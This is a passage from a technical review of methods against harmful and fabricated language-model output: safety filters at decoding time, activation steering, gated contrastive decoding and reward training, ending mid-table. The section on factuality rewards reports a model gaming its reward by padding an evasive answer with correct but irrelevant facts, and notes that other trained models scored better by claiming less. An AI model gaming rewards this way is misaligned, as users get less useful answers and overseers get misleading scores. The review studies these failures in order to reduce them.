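where $x \oplus t$ is the text with token $t$ added. Among all distributions that use only the permitted tokens, this one is closest to the model's own. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of $Z$, the KL divergence from the model is $-\log Z$.

Einbinder and colleagues use a simpler filter that keeps every token whose chance of a safe ending, $V$, is at least a threshold $c$. This is the same as the barrier filter with $h = V - c$ and $\gamma = 0$. They compare it with the Gibbs method, which multiplies every token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ and rescales. The table shows all three methods applied to the first word of a reply to a request that the model should refuse.

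| First word | Model | Chance of a safe ending | Value filter, c = 0.5 | Barrier, γ = 0.8 | Gibbs, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| First | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Before the reply begins, the chance of a safe ending is 0.725, so $h$ is 0.225. The barrier filter requires $h$ to be at least 0.18 after the next word. "Sure" would lower $h$ to 0.10, so the filter removes it even though the reply could still end safely. The value filter removes only "First", which raises the probability of "Sure". The barrier filter changes the distribution more, with a divergence of 0.69 nats compared with 0.11 for the value filter.

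*RBCBF* applies constraints for several rules at once. In a filter like the one above, a token would have to satisfy every rule, so each additional rule could only narrow the set of allowed tokens. According to the abstract, RBCBF produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods and other decoding-time controllers on prompts designed to defeat safety training, and violations recurred much less often. The abstract doesn't give figures for either improvement.

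### How much the barrier adds

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the classifier that computes $h$. The rule also lets $h$ shrink towards zero. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it can fall to about 1% of its starting value after 20 steps, and a small classifier error could then mean that the text is on the wrong side of the boundary. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a filter that keeps the text a set distance from the boundary. They prove that it works under stated conditions on the model and the classifier. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to the model's hidden states instead of its token probabilities.

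Miyaoka and Inoue tested whether their filter could keep text positive in tone, an easier goal than preventing harm. They chose 50 five-token openings that Llama 3 8B tended to continue in a neutral or negative way. Another language model scored the results.

| Setting | Positivity | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
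| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 0.548 |

At $\gamma = 0$, the filter only bans tokens that make the text negative or neutral. Higher values also limit how fast the score can fall, but this made little difference up to $\gamma = 0.8$. At $\gamma = 1$, where the score may never fall, the text became much more positive but began to include strings of unnatural hashtags, and the filter rejected about 10,500 candidate tokens per continuation.

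With an exact value function, the filter would always have at least one candidate. The current value is an average over the possible next tokens, so at least one of them must be at least as safe as the text so far. A classifier trained on whole texts doesn't guarantee this when it scores fragments.

### Leaving harmless responses alone

A filter with a threshold also makes it possible to limit false alarms. If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a given prompt safely, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses the filter would disturb is at most

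$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where the average is over prompts whose responses turned out safe. If $p$ is 0.90 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.8 at most 44%. The proof needs the exact value function. In practice, a small neural network estimates it from the model's hidden states, and the researchers set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses.

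In tests with models of up to 8B parameters, the filter kept responses closer to the model's normal output than the Gibbs method and Args decoding did at similar levels of safety. Helpfulness was about equal or slightly better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three sets of prompts, the share of harmless responses rose from 76% to 93.5%. The same 8B Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, a weakness that CARE's evaluation shares.

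### When a late alarm is early enough

Rollback in effect gives CARE a negative offset of up to 40 tokens. Its guard can therefore wait for several more words before classifying the text, as long as the harmful passage began inside the buffer.

If the harmful text began before the buffered portion, the reader has already seen part of it. A controller that searches the whole text for the decisive step, as *RBCBF* does, may need to go back further than a short buffer allows. The operator then has to hold back much more of the response or remove visible text, which the reader may already have copied.

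Rollback also can't undo an agent's actions outside the text, such as placing an order. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails that replace an agent's risky actions with safe ones in real time, and tested them in simulated driving and online commerce.

### Why harm is easier to judge than truth in unfinished text

A guard can often recognise harm from the question and the first sentences of the answer, because harmful instructions usually extend over many tokens and their wording shows their subject and purpose. A fabrication may depend on a single token, such as "Bergen" in place of "Trondheim", which a guard cannot identify as false from the wording alone.

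Harm classifiers still make mistakes on fragments. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might stop after the third word. Their remedy is to have the model write several tokens ahead and judge the longer text. CARE's guard may instead react late, when a harmful passage is well under way, because it is instructed to ignore vague or very short instances of harm.

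Harmful text is also easier to repair than fabricated text. The model can respond safely to nearly every harmful request by refusing, which takes no additional knowledge. After deleting "Bergen", a controller can have the model leave out the town, but the model can name the right town only if it knows it. If the model is confident about "Bergen", resampling will usually produce it again.

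## Steering and vision-language models: when and how strongly to intervene

Steering, unlike resampling, changes the model's activations before the model computes the next-token distribution, so a town other than "Bergen" may become the most probable. Most experiments on when and how strongly to steer use models that describe images or solve maths problems, and only some of their findings apply to text that a model writes from memory.

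### Adding a vector to the hidden state

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector $v$, to the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The remaining layers process the changed state as usual, so the change affects the probabilities of all candidate tokens.

Researchers often find a steering vector by running the model under two conditions and subtracting one average hidden state from the other. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which average (0.9, 0.2) in supported claims and (0.5, 0.4) in fabricated ones. The vector is then (0.4, −0.2), and steering adds $\alpha$ times this vector to the hidden state. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a state of (0.6, 0.3) moves to (0.8, 0.2), close to the average for supported claims. With $\alpha = 5$, it moves to (2.6, −0.7), far outside the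 range the later layers normally receive, and the text may become incoherent.

The vector contains every difference between the two conditions, including those unrelated to fabrication. If the fabricated claims came from longer sentences, steering with the vector would also change sentence length.

### HALMES: intervening before a wrong object

A vision-language model takes an image along with its text prompt, and it typically fabricates by naming an object that isn't in the image. *HALMES* describes a gate that checks the tokens before the object's name for warning signs and switches on contrastive decoding only when it finds them.

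The signal comes from attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. For every token, the controller records how much attention goes to the image in each part of the network, how much goes to the prompt and the text so far, the balance between text and image, and how widely the attention spreads. A small neural network combines these 1,156 numbers over a window of recent tokens into a risk score between 0 and 1.

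To train this network, the researchers had each model describe 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. The tokens before each object's name formed one example, labelled by whether the object was in the photograph. The network reached an AUROC of 0.91 on both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

The gate has two thresholds, which prevents rapid switching. It opens when the score stays above the higher one for a set number of tokens and closes when the score stays below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6, for example, a dip from 0.75 to 0.65 would not close an open gate.

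While the gate is open, contrastive decoding compares the model's logits with those it computes from a distorted input, such as a blurred photograph:

$$\ell'(x) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{original}}(x) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{distorted}}(x).$$

Suppose a photograph shows a table with a cup but no fork. The logits are 2.0 for "fork" and 1.8 for "cup". With the photograph blurred, they are 2.5 and 0.8, because forks are common on tables. At $\alpha = 1$, the new logits are 1.5 and 2.8. If these were the only candidates, the probability of "fork" would fall from 55% to 21%. A token with the same logit in both runs keeps that logit, unlike in the formula that CARE tested.

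The main tests combined the gate with five published versions of contrastive decoding. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object, averaged over the five versions. AMBER is a second set of labelled images. The column without intervention shows results from nucleus sampling.

| Test | No intervention | Every token | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 35.7% | 30.6% |
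| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 43.2% | 41.5% | 37.3% |
| AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.6% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| AMBER, InternVL3.5-8B | 34.3% | 37.5% | 31.8% |

Constant intervention made three of the four results worse than no intervention. The gate did better than constant intervention on three of the four, but on AMBER with Qwen3-VL-8B it gave no benefit, and both were worse than no intervention. On COCO, descriptions covered about as many of the objects in the image with the gate as with constant intervention, so the gate's gain there did not come from describing less.

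In most settings, the gate also improved around 60% of the descriptions that constant intervention had made worse. However, it worsened some that constant intervention had improved.

### Is it the timing or the amount?

A gated controller intervenes less often than a constant one, and that alone might explain an improvement. To test this, the researchers found that their gate was open about 70% of the time, then applied contrastive decoding to the same share of tokens without using the signal. The results are averages over the five versions of contrastive decoding on 100 COCO images.

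| Contrastive decoding applied | Wrong objects, share of mentions | Descriptions with a wrong object | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| At every token | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| At a random 70% of tokens | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| At seven tokens in every ten | 14.7% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When the gate is open | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

Intervening less often did not help by itself, so the gate's choice of tokens must matter. It is less clear what the gate responds to. The researchers discarded from the training data any correctly named objects that came after the first wrong one in a description. The remaining correct examples therefore tend to come earlier than the wrong ones, and the gate may partly have learned to recognise late text. Two of its inputs, the average attention per prompt token and per generated token, would normally fall as the text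 grows, and both were lower before wrong objects. A controller that simply stayed off for the first 30% of each description would test this.

The gate is also far from precise. The researchers chose thresholds that gave false alarms on at most 5% of correct validation examples, but the gate was open for most of the text even though only about one object in eight was wrong.

Chance may also partly explain why those thresholds did best in tuning. On a small AMBER subset set aside for tuning, 31% of descriptions contained a wrong object with the chosen pair, compared with 41 to 49% with five alternatives. In the main test, with the same model and version of contrastive decoding, the rate was 37.3% both with those thresholds and with constant intervention.

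A detector trained on one model works less well on another. When researchers swapped the detectors for two models, false alarms rose from 13% to 34% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 20% to 34% on InternVL3.5-8B. An external model doesn't depend on one network's activations, and one far outperformed internal signals in the detector comparison in *Journey Before Destination* (2025). Running an external model at every token would take much more compute than running the small network.

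The gate and its frequency-matched test are the useful parts of this work for fabrication in text. Contrastive decoding against a blurred image can't be applied to text alone. A model with a source document could instead compare its logits with and without the document, but a model writing about Tveitnes from memory has no comparable input to remove.

### EGDR: letting entropy move the threshold

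In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) kept the correction fixed and changed only the condition for applying it. Their controller, EGDR, steers more readily after a token the model was uncertain about.

The steering vector is based on the average difference between LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states when it correctly answered questions about images and its hidden states when the same answers were replayed with the image masked. This difference points towards states that depend on the image. The final vector leaves out the part that matched a direction associated with wrong guesses when the image was masked.

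The risk at each token is the negative cosine between the current hidden state and the vector. A basic gate steers when

$$R = -\cos(h, v) > \tau.$$

Alvi and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 80th percentile of the risk measured on correct answers, which was −0.094. EGDR then lowers the threshold according to the entropy of the previous token's distribution:

$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \tau - w\,\hat{e}\,|\tau|.$$

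Here $\hat{e}$ is the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 0.5 in the main tests. At the highest entropy, the threshold falls to −0.141. A state with a cosine of 0.12 has a risk of −0.12, so the basic gate would not steer it, but EGDR would if the previous token's entropy was high enough.

EGDR's controller uses the previous token's entropy because steering happens inside the network, before the current token's distribution has been computed. This could make it one token late. If the brief entropy spike at the start of an error occurs at the wrong object's name, the threshold is lowest just after that name. The controller would be on time only if uncertainty also rises before the name.

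The main test used descriptions of COCO images, 500 in each of ten samples.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Descriptions with a wrong object | Wrong objects, share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| EGDR, w = 0.5 | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |
| EGDR, w = 1 | 71.3% | 29.5% | 13.8% |

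Of EGDR's three-point lead over the original gate, 1.5 points come from steering more often and 1.5 from using entropy to choose when to steer. Alvi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call this margin modest. The fixed gate had already achieved most of the reduction.

That reduction is hard to interpret, because the share of descriptions with an error nearly halved while the share of wrong objects barely changed. If every object had the same independent chance of being wrong, these figures would imply about 4.5 objects per description without steering and about 2.3 with EGDR. Yet the average length fell only from 96 to 88 words. Steered descriptions may therefore name fewer objects, or the errors may cluster in fewer descriptions. Alvi and colleagues suggest that future work measure how many real objects each description covers, which would distinguish between these explanations.

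EGDR's vector was not tested with the gate always open. The nearest comparison is VTI, an earlier method that steers every layer with a different vector. With VTI, 36.0% of descriptions still contained a wrong object, and their length fell to 78 words. VTI also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, by 5.1 points, whereas EGDR raised it by 2.1.

On a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the share of descriptions with an error fell from 30.0% to 26.0% with the fixed gate and to 24.5% with EGDR. The controller adds about 2% to the time per token and needs no second run of the model. Its gate would work on text without an image, but researchers would need a different vector, such as one that separates supported from fabricated claims.

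### Is decoding already too late?

A model processes the whole prompt before generating anything, in a step called prefill. Alvi and colleagues cite an opposing view from *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which argues that steering during decoding amplifies the remaining errors because each error leads to more. Steering during prefill would change the stored states that every later token draws on, so it could act before the first error. But it can't respond to a risk that first appears during decoding, such as at the fortieth token.

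Alvi and colleagues respond by testing descriptions of different lengths. EGDR led the fixed gate by 0.5 points in descriptions of up to 64 tokens, 1.5 points at 128 and 3.0 at 512. Both gates act during decoding, though, so the test doesn't compare decoding with prefill.

Their results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B bear on the argument more directly because they include descriptions generated without steering. Compared with no steering, the fixed gate reduced the share of wrong objects by 13% at 64 tokens, 15% at 128 and 16% at 512. If steering amplified the remaining errors, its benefit should have shrunk as the descriptions got longer. Prefill steering might still work better, but only a direct comparison could show that.

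The clearest evidence for acting early comes from a reasoning task. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wanted to make models reason step by step without asking them to. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to look for features that were more active when the model was prompted to reason.

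Boosting one such feature in Llama-3.1-8B at only the first generated token raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 24.5% to 73.3%. Prompting the model to reason step by step gave 79.3%. In one example, the most probable first token changed from an answer-like symbol to "Let", a common way to begin an explanation.

To study timing, He and colleagues instead applied the boost at a single later token and varied its position. Earlier boosts consistently worked better. The effect of boosting one feature dropped sharply after the first token and soon almost disappeared, while the effect of boosting ten features together faded more gradually.

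The task partly explains this result. When told to answer directly, the model often stops after about three tokens, so a later boost comes when the answer is written or nearly so. A biography has dozens of claims, so a controller that misses the first can still act before later ones. The sweep is therefore good evidence that the opening of a response can determine how the model proceeds, but weak evidence about the best offset within a long text. The result agrees with *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, in which correct and fabricated outputs diverged at the first generated token.

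Steering also didn't supply missing knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, boosting the feature left accuracy at about 28%. The feature was more active when the model reasoned, but among answers to the same kind of prompt, its activity didn't predict which were correct. An early intervention might similarly make a model more cautious about Tveitnes's childhood without making it more likely to name Trondheim.

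### Triggered prompts against a fixed schedule

A trigger can start an intervention only after it detects something to react to, which causes a delay. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether this delay matters in long conversations, using prompts instead of steering. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Models tend to drift from such a role back to their usual behaviour over a conversation.

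The experiment covered 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. A fixed schedule inserted a prompt after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. A triggered version inserted one whenever the score had moved at least 4.3 or 4.4 points from its first value, depending on the severity of the role. The prompt either repeated the full description of the student or briefly reminded the model of it.

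| Prompt | Timing | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | Fixed | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered | 38% |
| Brief reminder | Fixed | 22% |
| Brief reminder | Triggered | 27% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | Triggered | 87% |

For the first two kinds of prompt, the difference between fixed and triggered timing was not statistically significant. The triggered versions also intervened more often, typically four or five times compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger must wait for the deviation to grow large enough to detect, whereas a schedule can act earlier. They caution that the result applies to their threshold, which the scores crossed often.

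The last row comes from a different use of the ratings. A separate model compared each symptom's current score with its starting value and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed. This worked far better, with a median of three interventions. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to correct it.

The 87% may overstate the advantage, because the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the raters scored. The researchers also tested these instructions only with triggered timing, so a fixed schedule might have worked just as well.

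Persona drift is only partly comparable to fabrication, because it builds up over many turns and the student's next reply can return to the role. A wrong town name takes only one token, so a trigger that waits for visible evidence acts too late. A fixed schedule wouldn't solve this either, because a controller can't know in advance which token will name a town. Specific corrections are probably useful against fabrication too, and LettucePrevent's rule for numbers already works this way.

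### Learning how strongly to intervene

Alvi et al. steered at a constant strength, using a coefficient of 1.1 on a vector of length 1. He et al. multiplied a feature's usual activity by a coefficient that ranged from 15 to 70, depending on the model. These coefficients can't be compared across methods, and every new model needs its own tuning.

The layer matters too, because a strength that helps at one layer can do harm at the next. When Alvi and colleagues applied the same strength at different layers, F1 on yes/no questions about images was 82.1 at layer 27, 88.6 at layer 30 and 72.4 at layer 31, the last one they tried.

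*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to choose the strength of the intervention for each input. The controller selects a group of neurons (the individual units of the network) and the type and size of the change, which can be adding noise, scaling the activations or setting them to zero, for example. A learned mask and a measure of each neuron's influence on the current input then narrow the change to particular neurons.

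Training rewards the controller for choices that reduce fabrication while keeping the answer relevant and fluent. The controller's inputs include scores for the model's uncorrected answer, so the model must answer once before the controller can act. The controller therefore adjusts the intervention strength per answer, not per token.

The tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 44.3%. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 75.1%, but the share of informative ones fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. Some of the gain in truthfulness may therefore come from less informative answers.

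To find out which parts mattered, the researchers replaced the learned choices with random ones on four multiple-choice tests.

| Controller | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.8% |
| Fixed steering vector | 73.4% |
| Learned choices | 73.7% |
| Random neurons | 68.8% |
| Random type and size of change | 65.7% |
| Both random | 63.4% |

Changing randomly chosen neurons brought no improvement on average, and making random changes to well-chosen neurons worsened results. Zhang and colleagues state that removing both learned parts lowers the score by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. But in their figures, removing both lowers the score by 10.3 points, less than the 12.8-point sum of the separate losses (4.8 and 8.0).

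Beating random choices is weak evidence that strength should vary. Contrastive activation addition, the fixed steering vector in the table, is a more informative comparison, and it came within 0.3 points of the learned controller. On these tests, adapting the intervention to each input added almost nothing to a good fixed setting. The tests cover story endings, the sentiment of film reviews, yes/no questions and pronouns, so they provide little evidence about fabrication. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the learned controller led the fixed vector by 1.1 points.

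Chakrabarti varied offset and dose together, but none of these experiments did the same with timing and strength. A weak intervention before an error might work as well as a strong one after it, but testing timing and strength separately can't reveal such a trade-off.

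## Training against fabrication, and how it compares

A controller has to act on every answer, whereas training changes the model's weights once. Researchers who favour training argue that models fabricate partly because earlier training rewarded guessing, and that a better reward can correct this. Several experiments support this view, although the trained models often improve by claiming less.

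### Why pretraining leaves errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's own probabilities can serve as the judge, which accepts any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. If this judge is often wrong, the model must also write many wrong statements:

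$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's error rate on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. In this formula, $\delta$ measures how far the total probability the model gives to accepted statements differs from their share of the training text, not the gap between two models. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

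Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and other people's birthdays contain no pattern that would reveal the right one. If the training text never gives the date, the judge does no better than chance, so its error rate is about 50% and the bound on the model's error rate is close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

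The bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. The theory also doesn't attribute every error to missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly by spelling the word out letter by letter.

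### When should a model guess?

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing instead. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right about Tveitnes's childhood, guessing scores 0.40 points on average and abstaining scores zero. A model that is trying to maximize its score should therefore guess however unsure it is.

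A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. If $c$ is the chance of being right and $w$ is the penalty, a guess earns $c - (1-c)w$ on average. This is positive only when

$$c > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty must therefore be $t/(1-t)$.

| Confidence needed | Penalty | Average score at 40% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
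|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. They call this an open rubric in the revised version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They suggest adding such rubrics to existing benchmarks because special tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards. The same model could then guess freely in a quiz and abstain more often in a medical record.

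This works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 96% confident in Bergen would give the wrong answer even with a penalty of 9. Like an entropy controller, training on penalties alone therefore doesn't stop confident errors.

### Rewarding abstention

The three reward experiments discussed here all use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt and a program scores them. The algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model's next-token distributions close to the original ones.

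*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model writes eight answers to a question, and two are right, two are abstentions and four are wrong, the average reward is −0.25. The abstentions score above average, so they become more likely. With four right answers, two wrong and still two abstentions, the average is +0.25 and abstentions become less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, which matches Kalai's threshold of 50%.

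If every answer except a right one gets −1, an abstention earns the same as a wrong guess. Wei and colleagues also trained models with this reward, which directly tested the claim about incentives. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. Answers not counted in the table are abstentions.

| Training | Wrong, no documents | Right, no documents | Wrong, documents | Right, documents |
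|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Three-level reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers and more wrong ones, while abstentions disappeared, as Kalai and colleagues predicted. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds. Its accuracy was only about one point lower than the original model's, but six to eight points lower than that of the model trained to maximise right answers.

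The models learned from only one of the four question sets, CRAG, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar questions. The training didn't harm their arithmetic, and accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. The final rate of wrong answers on CRAG ranged from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judge models, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. If abstaining earns $a$, a guess is worthwhile only when $c$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$.

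| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a neutral reward is best because it gives the highest score when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. But that measure uses the same weights as the neutral reward. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 model would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as does the best threshold for a controller.

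### One mistake loses the whole reward

A biography is harder to score as simply right or wrong, but Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a single binary reward for both short and long responses. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a verifier model, Qwen3-32B, compared each response with the most relevant passages from those pages. The response got 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

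This reward strongly encourages a model to leave out doubtful claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting a source, a response with 30 independent claims earns the reward 21% of the time. With 14 claims, that rises to 49%. Dropping the claims most likely to be wrong raises the chance of earning the reward the most.

"I don't know" receives the same reward as a right answer, so the reward alone would never favour a guess. The penalty for departing from the original model has to keep the model giving right answers. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative responses with few errors.

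The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is VeriScore, a continuous reward that measures the share of claims that the evidence supports. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of responses.

| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, chat topics | Wrong answers, PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7 |
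| Continuous reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9 |

In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about three-quarters of its wrong claims. To be this selective, it must have had some information about which claims were doubtful, as the experiments with probes also suggest. It didn't replace the wrong claims with right ones, so the biographies gave readers no more correct information than before.

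On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. It answered about 18% of all questions correctly, down from about 20% before training. When the instructions required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the facts.

The average score on ten tests of other skills rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 61.6 to 62.2, and fell slightly for Qwen3-4B, from 58.7 to 58.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why they found no serious damage.

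Another weakness of the reward is that it penalises only claims contradicted by a small collection of pages. If no page mentions Tveitnes's father, the model can invent his profession without losing the reward. The final evaluation counted such claims as unsupported. It used GPT-4.1 and its smaller version to extract and check claims, so the verifier used in training did not also grade the result.

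### How a model can exploit a factuality reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, kept a continuous reward but added two terms to stop the model from exploiting it. They had found that reasoning models fabricated more than comparable models that answer directly. For example, on average 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's. They suggest that training on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy.

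For a response with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,B.$$

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response over a reference model's and 0 otherwise, which rewards relevance. A response whose only claim is supported gets 0.50 from the first term, while one with 50 claims, all supported, gets 0.98.

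In an early run without the relevance term, the model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying he was an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how often this kind of evasion worked for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the response to the original model's.

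| Reward terms | Claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores wrote the responses the judge liked least. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded their main model for precision and relevance and gave detail zero weight. That model halved the number of unsupported claims and wrote 23% more supported ones, so it did not improve only by leaving claims out, as the model trained with the binary reward did.

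This result complicates the claim that binary rewards preserve quality better. The continuous reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* lowered response quality, but the description of that baseline includes no relevance term. A fair test would compare the binary reward with the full formula on the same model.

Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but its responses won only 37.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The researchers did not have people check any of these results. They used VeriScore both as the reward and as the final measure, although with different underlying models.

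### Changing the representation instead of the reward

Chakrabarti describes the account by Kalai and colleagues as a "training-time knowledge gap" and objects that it can't explain all fabrications, partly because a different architecture can reduce errors without more data or parameters. This description leaves out incentives and poor models, which Kalai and colleagues also blame.

The evidence comes from Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. Their method sends the same text through several parallel streams of one model and combines the results. Each stream has its own small trainable matrices, so the streams can process the text differently. If each stream's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average over $P$ streams has a variance of

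$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{P} + \rho\right).$$

Four streams leave a quarter of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, and 62.5% if the correlation is 0.5. If the errors are identical, the extra streams don't reduce the variance. Training therefore includes a penalty that makes the streams' activations less alike. This is the variance of errors in the hidden state, so it differs from the decoding risk in Chakrabarti's later work.

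The training method was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and compared with another training method and two decoding-time methods. The decoding-time methods were context-aware decoding, which compares the model's logits with and without the supplied text, and activation decoding, which adjusts the logits using the model's internal activations.

| Method | Applied during | Score on hallucination tests | Score on knowledge and general tests |
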